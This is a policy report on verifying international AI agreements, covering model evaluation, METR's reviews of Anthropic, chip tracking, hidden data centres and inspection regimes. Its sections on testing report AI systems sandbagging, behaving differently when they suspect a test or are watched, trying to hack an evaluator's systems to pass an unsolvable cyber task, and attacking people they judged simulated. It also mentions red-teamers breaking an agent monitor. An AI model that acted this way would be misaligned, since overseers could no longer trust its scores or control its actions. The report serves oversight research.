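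Testers should also be able to read the model's reasoning, the text that many models write while working towards an answer and that developers often hide from customers. It can show whether a model failed to find the answer or was sandbagging, the researchers' term for deliberately giving a wrong answer after finding the right one. *Are AI models deliberately underperforming to evade control?* (2026), a summary by the law firm CMS, reports that AISI found models can sandbag when told to, but had no evidence that they did so spontaneously.

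METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI models, used this kind of access when it evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5 in 2025. METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025) explains that an AI system reviewed GPT-5's reasoning, which helped METR conclude that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. OpenAI also answered an "assurance checklist" about whether the measurements might be misleading. Its answers increased METR's confidence, but a verifier who suspected OpenAI of lying would have to give them less weight.

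Reasoning text may become less useful for detecting sandbagging. IAPS's policy paper *Evaluation Awareness* points out that much of what is known about sandbagging comes from reading this text, and recommends that developers keep it open to monitoring. But newer models can do more without writing anything down. 凤凰网科技 reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without any written working. The previous limit among the models AISI had tested was about six minutes. A model that can do this might also be able to plan a deliberate failure without leaving a trace in the text.

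Scores can also be misleadingly high, because models sometimes cheat. UK AISI describes a cyber test that its staff had accidentally made unsolvable. The model wrote code and ran it on an outside internet service to try to get into AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. If it had succeeded, an automatic scorer might have recorded a pass. Someone needs to read the transcripts to catch such cheating.

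Elicitation is hard to do in an enclave that releases only a number, because testers need to read what went wrong, change the prompt or the tools, and try again many times. A developer who wanted a low score would prefer a fixed test in a sealed machine, with one attempt per question. The testers could do the elicitation first, with deep access at the developer's site, and then use the most effective set-up they found as the agreed program for the enclave. Their report would need to state how many attempts they allowed, which tools and safeguards were on, and how much time they spent looking for a better set-up.

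### A model that suspects a test

Even good elicitation can't establish how a model behaves when it detects no test. UK AISI defines evaluation awareness as a model recognising an evaluation and changing its behaviour as a result. This matters most in alignment evaluations, which test whether a model tends to act against the wishes of the people it works for. A model that recognises such a test can behave well until the test ends.

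In December 2026, UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* reported that a pre-release Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. That leaves very few cases from which to predict the model's behaviour in ordinary use, although it doesn't mean the model was sure it was being evaluated or acted differently as a result.

Suppose testers run 1,000 cases and see no bad behaviour. By the usual rule of thumb, they can be 95% confident that the true rate in such tests is below 3 ÷ 1,000, or 0.3%. If the model suspected a test in 960 of those cases, only 40 remain, and the limit rises to 3 ÷ 40, or 7.5%. Even that limit may be too low, because the 40 cases may have been unusually simple, or the model may have suspected a test without writing it down.

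Counts of how often a model says it suspects a test are hard to interpret. A web page also called *Evaluation Awareness* summarises Anthropic's findings on an earlier model, Claude Mythos Preview, which commented on being in a test about 30% more often than Claude Opus 4.6 did. Anthropic thought this was mostly because the model refused more often and worded its refusals differently, and saw less sign of a large change in how it reasoned about tests.

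According to 凤凰网科技, AISI also found that models sometimes acted differently depending on whether someone was monitoring them, which is some evidence that awareness affects behaviour. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind AISI's post, concludes that many of the properties that let people monitor AI agents are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected.

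Testers and developers both acknowledge the problem. UK AISI found that Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.7 didn't spontaneously try to sabotage safety research, but said it couldn't rule out that the models had behaved differently because they recognised the evaluation. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, lists among its limitations that evaluation awareness may be more common than the company believes.

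A certified pass in an alignment test shows only that the model behaved well under the test conditions, and it may have suspected throughout that it was being tested. Tests of ability suffer less from this problem, because a model that completes a task has shown that it can, even if it recognised the test. However, a model that suspects a test might deliberately underperform.

Bad behaviour also remains informative. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examined the AISI incident by recreating the test in simulation. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was attacking were part of the simulation. It also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that the attack would harm real people. The paper recommends treating bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions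 a simulation. An institute that receives another body's results should therefore give more weight to a reported failure than to a reported pass.

More realistic tests would make a pass stronger evidence. AISI has built a tool that simulates the environments in which people use models. Realism is harder to achieve in an enclave, where the model has no access to live websites or real colleagues, but testers could load recordings of real work. They should also report how often the model's output expressed suspicion that it was being tested, and give separate results for the cases in which it didn't.

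### What METR could check at Anthropic

METR's work in autumn 2026 shows how much an outside body can check with internal access. Anthropic had claimed that, as of July 2026, there was a low risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models (a tendency to act against human wishes). In October, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined that claim for METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report and described their review as relatively lightweight.

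METR's reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the company's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it, but it redacted nothing, and METR made only minor changes in response to its comments.

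In November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, this time with much more access than before. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic for 11 weeks. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on benchmark scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. METR took no payment, but it had free use of Anthropic's models. Lorica points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026) that METR still didn't have unrestricted access to Anthropic's internal systems or unreleased models.

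METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. Its main measure, an index of benchmark scores, was rising 1.9 times as fast as before (95% range 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave factors from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included other developers' models, the factor fell to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores had understated its models' abilities or because its models were less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals'. METR guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current speed-up, but considered this estimate very uncertain.

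METR also compared this evidence with Anthropic's public statements. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) describes how the public and private versions of the company's report differed. The public version stated that AI had made research much faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version gave a central estimate just below two, which Anthropic considered more likely too high than too low, but added that exceeding two overall seemed plausible. METR calculated from figures in the private version that one of the company's leading indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

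No outsider could have discovered that difference without internal access. On November 10, five days after METR published its findings, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones.

Readers can't check most of METR's reasoning, however. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it did this to remove confidential information that could speed up other AI developers. METR kept the right to reveal that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

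A third party couldn't repeat METR's assessment from the published version. It could test Anthropic's released models and estimate a trend from their scores, but it would lack the data on unreleased models and the records that METR used to estimate AI's contribution. METR notes that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so a second team might reach a different answer even with access to those records. METR also depended partly on what Anthropic chose to show it.

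A second reviewer would help with the problem of interpretation. Anthropic could commit to the files METR used, and METR could publish their fingerprint with its report. A national institute that later got confidential access could confirm that it had the same files and analyze them itself. This wouldn't prove that the files were accurate or complete, but the institute would no longer have to rely on METR's interpretation of them.

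Some checks depend less on the developer's records. In October 2026, METR reported that one of its employees and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, had spent three weeks attacking OpenAI's internal system for monitoring AI agents. They found several new vulnerabilities. A successful attack is direct evidence of a weakness, but a failed one would be weak evidence of security, just as a low score on a test is weak evidence that a model lacks an ability.

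Giving more reviewers access also gives thieves more targets. METR disclosed in August 2026 that attackers had stolen one of its access keys for public models earlier in the year and had later probed its public systems. It believes they reached no sensitive information. Developers will still weigh the risk of theft when several institutes ask to see the same files.

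## Would these checks together catch a government that meant to cheat?

Together, the checks would probably catch a government that ran a large forbidden training programme at a site inspectors could enter. They would be much less reliable at catching one that used a few thousand chips at an undeclared site. Governments are also harder to check than companies. Baker and colleagues warn that a government could get chip designers, manufacturers, cloud providers and users to collude against the verifier.

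### Why designers stack independent checks

If a verifier has several ways to detect cheating, none of them has to be nearly perfect. If three methods each have a 50% chance of exposing a violation, and they fail independently, the chance that at least one exposes it is 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. MIRI's *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* points out that the verifier has an advantage over defenders in ordinary computer security, who can lose a secret through a single mistake. A government that cheats has to avoid every detection method, and the verifier can keep adding more.

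This only works if the methods really are independent. Two meters from the same dishonest supplier may both fail for the same reason.

The methods also have to cover every way of cheating. Suppose a verifier has a 99% chance of catching hidden work in known data centres but only a 30% chance of finding a secret data centre. A government that understood this would build a secret one, so the chance of catching it would be 30%, and adding sensors to the known ones wouldn't help. Baker and colleagues therefore judge a scheme by the weakest of its four tasks: confirming the declared work, checking that it obeys the rule, ruling out other work on known chips, and finding undeclared chips. They add that a government might commit a small violation under each of two tasks, so the limit for each should be stricter than the overall limit.

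How good the whole scheme must be depends on what a government could gain by cheating. Parshall (2026), in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring*, uses a formula from the theory of inspections. A rational government cheats only if its chance of being caught is below

gain ÷ (gain + penalty)

A 50% chance of detection is enough to deter a government from cheating if the gain from cheating equals the penalty for being caught, but the chance has to be 90% if the gain is nine times the penalty. A government that expected a secret model to give it lasting military superiority might accept almost any risk.

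### What each of the six layers could catch

Baker and colleagues define a layer as a set of similar methods that covers all four tasks, so that one complete layer could verify compliance even if the others failed. They propose six layers, three that depend on hardware and three that depend on people.

Security features inside the AI chips give the most direct view, because the chips would sign a record of the models, data and code they processed. That record could expose a false declaration that looked plausible from outside. This check also needs the most preparation, because researchers have often broken such features. In 2020 a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Manufacturers usually can't repair a hardware flaw in a finished chip, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

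Network taps between the chips could expose hidden work even if the chips produced false records. Simple taps would fit existing data centres, but they would record only part of the traffic. To record all of it, companies would have to redesign the hardware that connects the chips.

The third hardware layer combines sensors, such as power meters, with reruns of declared work on trusted chips. It could expose undeclared work even if the verifier couldn't decrypt the traffic. The sensors provide only an estimate of how much computing took place, so a small amount of hidden work could fall within the margin of error. The most precise version might need a sensor for every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them.

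Baker and colleagues expect that cheaters could get around all three hardware layers until research makes substantial progress. They recommend that developers build and pilot the tools, then have leading security experts attack them, and only then mass-produce them.

The layers that depend on people need little preparation:

- In a whistleblower programme, employees could confidentially see what their employer had declared and meet the verifier regularly in person. They could report violations anonymously, perhaps for a reward.
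- In interviews, the verifier would question employees who hadn't come forward, and look for contradictions between their accounts.
- National intelligence agencies could recruit sources, intercept communications and break into computers. This layer can work without the other government's cooperation, though third countries would find the evidence hard to check.

Any of these could expose a secret data centre or a plot to tamper with the sensors in a known one. Their reliability is uncertain because it depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. The published credits list 287 contributors for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. If each person who knew of a violation had an independent 1% chance of revealing it, the chance of a leak would be 94% for a team of 287 and 18% for a team of 20.

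Baker and colleagues noted in 2025 that AI could reduce the number of people a project needs. This is now a serious problem for these layers, since AI already writes most of the code at companies such as Anthropic. However, people would still have to build and maintain the data centres.

### What inspectors could do before the tools are ready

The Oxford report by Harack and colleagues and the MIRI study by Scher and Thiergart seem to disagree about how soon these checks could work. Harack and colleagues estimated that making rules on data-centre computation verifiable would take five years of serious effort. Scher and Thiergart think that governments with the political will could probably verify many agreements even if they needed to do so very soon.

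Most of the disagreement comes from different assumptions about access. Harack and colleagues assume that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work, that a treaty might have to cover that work, and that the verifier must check it without learning the secrets. Scher and Thiergart imagine governments alarmed enough to let inspectors in, and argue that physical access can often replace technology that doesn't exist yet. Baker and colleagues fall between the two, with layers that rely on people and are available early, and confidential hardware checks that come later.

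The three reports agree that chips are the best thing to track, that verifiers need to combine several methods, and that most of the technical tools still need development. Harack and colleagues stress that a state can't reliably learn from outside what another state's computers are doing, so the government under suspicion has to cooperate. They think states could already verify an agreement to pool AI resources for a shared goal, but that detailed rules on AI-enabled weapons would remain hard to verify even after five years of work.

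MIRI's 2026 summary says some physical inspections could begin almost immediately, but those would only count and guard the chips. Scher and Thiergart still considered it difficult to show that known chips weren't doing a large training run.

AI Frontiers' *An International AI Slowdown Is Ready Whenever Politicians Are* (2026) proposes a much more intrusive check, called whole-lab inspection. American and Chinese inspectors would work inside each other's AI companies and could read internal messages, code, experiment logs and records of chip use. AI agents could help them search this material. The article acknowledges that inspectors would learn trade secrets, but argues that a determined state can already steal most of them. This argument is reasonable for commercial secrets but less convincing for military work, and a government that tolerates some risk of theft may still not want to give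 its rival permanent access.

The following table compares what verifiers could do now, if governments granted this much access, with what would require new tools.

| Task | Possible now, with intrusive access | Needs new tools |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm the declared work | Inspectors read code and logs and question staff | Reruns in a closed cluster that both sides trust |
| Check that it obeys the rule | Inspectors examine the data and test the model on site | Sealed tests that release only a verdict |
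| Rule out other work on known chips | Inspectors watch the site, or the operator switches the chips off | Taps, sensors or secure chips that can resist a state |
| Find undeclared chips | Sales records, satellite images, intelligence and whistleblowers | Reliable ways to find small sites |

Switching chips off is the crudest of these measures, but inspectors can check it more easily than any claim about what running chips are doing. MIRI's draft treaty relies on it where other checks fail (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*). The treaty would also give inspectors continuous physical access to chips at first. Later, tamper-resistant chips would reduce the number of inspections and allow more kinds of work.

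### Finding chips that nobody declared

Verifiers can search for hidden data centres with satellites, and they don't need the other government's permission. Large sites are visible mainly because of their cooling equipment, as Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* explains. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examine how quickly this clue disappears as sites get smaller:

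| Chips (H100 or equivalent) | Power | Cooling equipment | How unusual it looks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large water-cooled plant, often with cooling towers | Very unusual for a building of about 2,000 square metres |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Similar to a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Fits in a 12-metre container, with nothing distinctive outside |

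They conclude that satellites reliably reveal sites above about 10 MW and may miss smaller ones. The 10 MW figure comes from a single computer classifier, which recognised every data centre above that size in its sample and missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites.

Even so, the limit is uncomfortably high. At the speeds used earlier to count compute, 10,000 H100s can do 10²⁵ FLOP in a month. A site with 1,000 chips, which satellites might well miss, would need about ten months. (Both times would halve if the developer could train with 8-bit numbers.)

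These estimates also assume nobody is trying to hide the site. If a government is, Koopmanschap and Barten don't think verifiers can rule out hidden sites of 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult. Infrared images, which show waste heat, could help confirm a suspicion, but *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) finds that heat would probably reveal an underwater data centre only if it was running in very shallow or calm water. Large training runs also need frequent hands-on repairs, which are extremely hard to do underwater and much easier in a mine. Satellites and supply records would be most likely to reveal an underwater site during construction. Builders could disguise an underground site as a mine or a civil engineering project, though it may be easier to find than an underwater one once finished.

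Images also can't show who is using a data centre. 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters* quotes Epoch AI's warning that even a perfect analysis of a site may not reveal which company rents it. Epoch AI also warns that many sites below 100 MW get less attention and could together hold significant compute.

Electricity records can reveal much smaller sites. Parshall calculates that 16 H100s and their cooling draw about 26 kilowatts day and night, as much as 20 American households. Few businesses use power that steadily. In one set of measurements, only 0.8% of buildings that averaged more than 50 kilowatts did. Utilities already look for hidden power use. In British Columbia, cannabis growers were stealing power at up to 4,000 sites, each using roughly as much as 16 chips. The utility compared the power entering each part of its network with the power recorded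 by its customers' meters, and eventually cut the theft by more than 80%.

The method fails if a small site shares a meter with a much larger business. It also requires honest meter data. A government could use it to find a domestic company that was breaking the rules, but it would be much weaker against another government, which could falsify its own utilities' records.

Another way to search is to trace chip sales. According to Epoch AI figures cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, researchers using public sources traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but identified the buildings housing only 15% of the total. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace most of the other 4.5 million, leaving around a million unaccounted for. They treat that as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster. This limit is too high to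 be reassuring, because a million H100s in one place could do about 10²⁷ FLOP in a month.

New chips are easier to track. A single company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, three companies make the fast memory those chips need, and TSMC does almost all the advanced manufacturing. If verifiers tracked every new chip from the factory, they would have to find the older hidden ones only once, when the agreement began. According to AI Frontiers, manufacturers' production and sales records should let the two governments measure confidently how many chips exist. That seems right, but the public figures show that it is much harder to establish where they all are.

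### A fixed limit loosens every year

Better algorithms let developers train an equally capable model with less compute, so a fixed limit on FLOP allows more capable models each year. Parshall uses an estimate that algorithms currently become three times as efficient each year. At that rate, work that takes 10,000 chips today would take about 1,100 in two years and about 40 in five. Satellites might miss the site after the first year, and by the end of Harack and colleagues' five years, the chips would fit in a few racks. The rate may now be higher, given how much METR found AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

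Scher and colleagues respond by proposing restrictions on research as well as training. Their draft agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring above 10²², and prohibit research that would advance AI towards superintelligence or make the agreement harder to verify. Parshall cites an assumption that algorithms would improve by 50% a year under such rules. The number of chips needed would then fall from 10,000 to about 4,400 in two years and 1,300 in five. That is considerably slower than without the rules, but it depends on verifiers enforcing a ban on research, which is much easier to hide than a data centre.

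The parties could also lower the limit regularly. Koopmanschap and Barten find that this wouldn't make known chips fundamentally harder to check, because the verifier monitors each one anyway. But it would make hidden sites much harder to find, because the verifier would have to look for ever smaller ones.

Baker and colleagues accept that no agreement could keep a capability out of reach forever. They see verification as a way to watch the most advanced models, so that governments can understand new dangers and prepare defences before many others can build similar ones. This is more realistic than a permanent limit, but it will only help if governments use the time they gain.

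### Training spread over many sites

Developers can also train one model in several places. In a method called DiLoCo, each site trains its own copy of the model and only occasionally exchanges updates with the others. Parshall's calculations suggest that this adds little to the total compute needed unless there are many sites with little memory and slow connections. Harack and colleagues already allow for this in their five-year estimate.

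The best reply is to track chips instead of buildings, as Scher and Thiergart recommend. An inventory of chips would be short by a thousand whether the missing chips were in one building or 60. The MIRI draft therefore requires monitoring of any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth). It also limits the memory of unmonitored groups. In DiLoCo, each site has to hold a full copy of the model, so a memory limit forces the developer to use a smaller model and train it for longer.

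Dividing a run among more sites also gives inspectors more chances to find one. Parshall estimates how many random inspections a year the United States would need for a 95% chance of finding at least one site within two years, if each had 16 chips and was hidden behind a larger electricity user:

| Size of the hidden run | Hidden sites | Inspections a year |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁵ FLOP | 13 | 24,112 |
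| 10²⁶ FLOP | 131 | 2,649 |
| 10²⁷ FLOP | 1,313 | 267 |

For comparison, the US workplace-safety agency does about 30,000 inspections a year. Parshall's estimates rise to about 40,000, 6,700 and 800 if small sites can be hidden inside much larger businesses. Parshall assumes throughout that an inspector who visits the right building always finds the chips.

These results are encouraging for large runs and for a government checking its own companies, but they don't transfer easily to rival states. China and the United States would each have to let the other's inspectors visit thousands of ordinary businesses a year. The people involved might be a better source of evidence. Baker and colleagues think that whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence could still work if training moved onto thousands of consumer devices that no chip register covered, because so many people would have to take part.

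### Research that needs no large training run

Limits on training may miss much of what governments worry about if AI systems do the research themselves. Running AI agents takes far less compute than training a leading model. Suppose a hidden site has 1,000 H100s running at 10% of their top speed, which is typical when generating text. If the model has 100 billion weights and needs about 2 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, the chips could produce 500,000 tokens a second. That would be enough for 10,000 agents writing 50 tokens a second each, and the site would be too small for satellites to find reliably. The agents would need more chips to test their ideas, but many useful experiments are small.

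Inspectors could do quite a lot to counter cheating in a known laboratory. AI Frontiers suggests that they examine the jobs that use the most compute, check how much compute the company uses to run its own models, and limit how long agents may work without supervision. They could also read the data used in post-training, the later stages of training, to see which abilities the company was trying to improve.

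The best defence against a hidden laboratory may be to stop it from getting a capable model, because without one its chips can't run useful agents. Scher and Thiergart suggest strong security to keep the weights inside a data centre, and close monitoring of everything that leaves it. Baker and colleagues think secure chips and network taps might be able to confirm that a model's weights had stayed on monitored chips. They don't expect power sensors, or any of the layers based on people, to be reliable for such small operations. The two layers that could help are among those that need the most research, and neither would help if a government had copied the weights before monitoring began.

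### Alarms that prove nothing

More checks also mean more false alarms. Suppose each of the six layers has a 50% chance of exposing a real violation in a given year and a 5% chance of wrongly accusing an honest government. If they are independent, the results depend on how many alarms the parties require before they act:

| Alarms needed | Chance of catching a cheat | Chance of accusing an honest government |
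|---|---|---|
| One | 98% | 26% |
| Two | 89% | 3% |

If the parties treated every alarm as proof of cheating, they would accuse an honest government about once every four years, and the agreement might not last long. Waiting for a second alarm would avoid most of those accusations but let more cheats escape. The parties can get most of the benefit of both approaches if the first alarm leads only to questions and a second leads to something more serious.

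Baker and colleagues describe a series of steps for investigating a suspected violation. The verifier would first ask for an explanation, perhaps through a permanent commission of experts like those in earlier arms-control agreements. If the answer wasn't convincing, it would conduct more interviews and a larger sample of reruns at the suspicious site. The IAEA does something similar when it recounts all the material at a nuclear facility. Next, the verifier could ask for more detailed results than the agreement normally allows, and eventually ask to read the developer's code directly. In an extreme case, it could demand that the operator switch off some or all of its chips during the investigation. Other governments could also impose a partial penalty, so that a cheat couldn't build up a serious violation from many small, ambiguous ones.

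Even clear evidence of a violation may not show who was responsible, because a company might have broken the rules without its government's knowledge. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring governments and cloud providers to report violations on their territory or chips. Since they should notice a problem before foreign inspectors do, their silence would count as evidence that they were involved.

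The parties would need to agree in advance on a deadline for each step. Otherwise a cheating government could keep answering questions until its training run finished.

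## What can the national institutes do today, alone and together?

The national AI institutes already test models, and some of them do it well. Checking a developer's claims would also require access to the developer's systems, staff who can handle secrets, engineers who know chips and data centres, and a secure place to work.

### Who can get access, and who runs the tests

*Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) points out that UK AISI has no legal power to make companies share their models, and that only new legislation could change this. Companies have usually cooperated anyway. AISI has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, although a request from the White House interrupted its early access for 17 days in autumn 2026. Anthropic and OpenAI also work with both UK AISI and CAISI to find weaknesses in their models'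 safeguards.

CAISI's official task also relies on cooperation. According to NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), the US Secretary of Commerce told CAISI in June 2025 to write guidelines and help industry develop voluntary standards. CAISI also tests models, sometimes with UK AISI. *Updates on AISI's work*, from UK AISI, lists joint tests of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 in late 2024, and of the Chinese model Kimi K3 in July 2026.

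The EU AI Office is part of the European Commission, which can, under the EU's AI Act, demand information from the developer of a general-purpose model, obtain access to the model to evaluate it, and fine a developer that refuses.

Legal power is of little use to an institute that can't run the tests. Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues (2026), in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, compared the ten Network members' ability to do so. They used the published reports on the Network's three joint testing exercises, from November 2024, February 2025 and July 2025, to identify who designed the tests, who ran the models and who only worked on the results. The last column of the table gives their estimate of how many people from each institute the July 2025 report credits.

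| Institute | Exercises it led | Exercises in which it ran models | People credited, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 3 | 3 | 12 |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 3 | 11 |
| United States | 1 | 1 | Did not take part |
| Japan | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Australia | 0 | 2 | 14 |
| France | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| South Korea | 0 | 1 | 7 |
| EU AI Office | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Canada | 0 | 0 | 9 |
| Kenya | 0 | 0 | 4 |

These figures are rough, because the report on the first exercise names only its three leaders, and an institute may have run models without anyone recording it. The number of people credited also doesn't measure an institute's size. Australia, for instance, brought in researchers from the national science agency, a university and several outside organisations, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains*.

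Even so, Singapore and the UK led every exercise and ran most of the main tests. Canada wrote the analyses for Cantonese and Farsi, and Kenya wrote ten new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, but there is no record of either running the models. Singapore ran Kenya's tasks on its own platform and supplied the marking scheme. Adan and colleagues can't tell whether Canada and Kenya chose these roles. This division of labour matters for verification because an institute that only marks transcripts may notice a wrong mark, but it has to trust others about which model produced the transcript and with what settings.

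The institutes' roles in testing and writing guidance overlap. CAISI and the UK institute do both. France contributed its own cybersecurity test in the second exercise, and in the third it ran a variant of the agent tests on a model it hosted. South Korea repeated the agent tests at 11 temperature settings and on six more models. Japan ran its own tests in the second exercise but only translated, annotated and analysed in the third. The EU AI Office ran cybersecurity tests that others had designed.

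Adan and colleagues didn't compare the institutes' budgets, total staff, computing hardware or security clearances. An institute may have less trouble getting enough hardware than persuading a developer to trust it and finding staff who could defend it against a foreign intelligence service. Rerunning 300 segments of a 10²⁵ FLOP training run, as in the earlier example, would take about 100 chips for nine days.

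Some institutes are part of, or work with, organisations that have relevant expertise. CAISI is part of NIST, the US government's measurement agency. In France, the national metrology laboratory and the computer-science institute Inria set up a joint AI evaluation programme in 2024, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). Measurement experts could help calibrate power meters, though they wouldn't necessarily know how to inspect a data centre. AISI shares work with the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of the intelligence agency GCHQ and so has staff used to handling secrets.

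### What the Network has agreed

CSIS notes that the Network's founding statement, from the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, set no specific goals and only listed things that cooperation "may include", such as sharing resources and developing evaluations together. The members first met in San Francisco that November. *UK, US, EU Authorities Gather in San Francisco to Discuss AI Safety* (Jackson, 2024) reports that they signed a mission statement and reviewed the first joint test, and that the meeting brought more than $11 million in funding for research on AI-generated content.

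By the time the group changed its name in December 2025, it had narrowed its work to the science of evaluation. It met in San Diego that month and published its points of agreement in February 2026. According to UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations*, members agreed that evaluators should decide what they are testing for before they start, report their methods fully enough for others to repeat the test, state how uncertain the results are, and consider different languages and cultures. Members hadn't settled how much evaluators should disclose when a detailed report might help someone misuse a model, or how to test a whole AI system rather than the model inside it.

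Members of the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science completed their first guidance document, *Best Practice*, when they met again in Seoul in July 2026. *Best Practice* covers automated evaluations, in which software, often another AI model, marks the answers. It guides outside evaluators who use existing tests, from choosing a test to finding bugs in the results.

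The guidance's most detailed advice is about elicitation. If an evaluator keeps adjusting the prompt until the score on a set of questions stops rising, the prompt may suit only those questions. The guidance therefore recommends splitting the questions into three separate sets: two to five questions for first experiments, 70–80% for adjusting the prompt and settings, and 20–30% that the evaluator doesn't look at until the final run.

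This is sound practice, but it makes small tests less precise. A test with 500 questions would leave 100 to 150 for the final score. If the model got half of those right, the margin of error would be eight to ten percentage points either way (at 95% confidence). Two careful institutes that drew different final questions from the same test could easily get scores ten points apart. The guidance says, however, that the percentages are a rule of thumb and that the number of questions matters more.

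The guidance leaves out several of the evaluations that matter most for dangerous models:

- tests of AI agents, although much of the advice also applies to them;
- attempts to break through a model's safeguards;
- tests that only a specialist can mark;
- tests of how a model tends to behave, as opposed to what it can do;
- studies of how much a model helps a person with a task.

It also doesn't cover how to build a new test or interpret the results. The Network plans more guidance, particularly on agents, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026).

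The document assumes that the developer is honest. Evaluators should record the model's version and the company that served it, for example, but a dishonest developer could give a different model the same version name. Evaluators should also compare early results with the developer's own scores or other published results to check for a wrongly configured model. This helps to find accidental errors, but if the developer's scores were false and it served a weaker model to match them, the comparison would make the false scores look more credible.

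Some members cooperate more closely in pairs. The British and Australian institutes share information about what the most advanced models can do, under a May 2026 agreement described in the UK government's *UK and Australia pact on fast-moving AI security risks*. The UK also made a joint statement on AI safety with Germany in June, although Germany isn't a member of the Network.

### Do two institutes get the same result from the same test?

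The Network has tried running tests jointly three times, and Adan and colleagues found no later published exercise.

| | November 2024 | February 2025 | July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Led by | US, UK, Singapore | Singapore, Japan, UK | Singapore, UK |
| Subject | Mathematics, reading, languages | Safeguards, cybersecurity | Agents: fraud, data leaks, cybersecurity |
| Models tested | Llama 3.1 405B | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 27B | One closed and three open |
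| Languages | 14 in one test | 10 | 9 |
| Size | Three public benchmarks | Over 6,000 newly translated prompts; 130,800 cybersecurity samples | 156 tasks per language; 119 cybersecurity tasks |

The first exercise is the only one with published scores from several institutes side by side. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2024) reported that three institutes gave Meta's Llama 3.1 the same set of school mathematics problems. All three showed the model eight worked examples and had it reason step by step. The model scored 89.9% in Singapore's test, 94.8% in the UK's and 96.4% in the US's.

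The teams then shared their code and logs and read the transcripts together. The gap came from how the software picked the final answer out of the model's text and how much text the model could write before the software cut it off. After corrections, Singapore's score rose by 6.3 points to 96.2%, and the three results were within 1.6 points of each other.

The second test measured reading comprehension and included questions that the text did not answer. This time the teams deliberately used different prompts. The American team spent longer improving its instructions and had the model reason before answering. The model scored 82.7 in the American test, 77.5 in Singapore's and 73.3 in the UK's. If this had been a test of a dangerous ability with an agreed limit of 80, the model would have exceeded the limit only in the American test.

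Honest institutes can disagree by five to ten points about a model whose weights anyone can download, and they can remove much of the difference if they see each other's code and logs. Sharing these may be hard when the model is secret. A developer might let an institute test a new model but forbid it to send transcripts abroad, so nobody could find out whether a six-point gap came from a bug or from a different version of the model.

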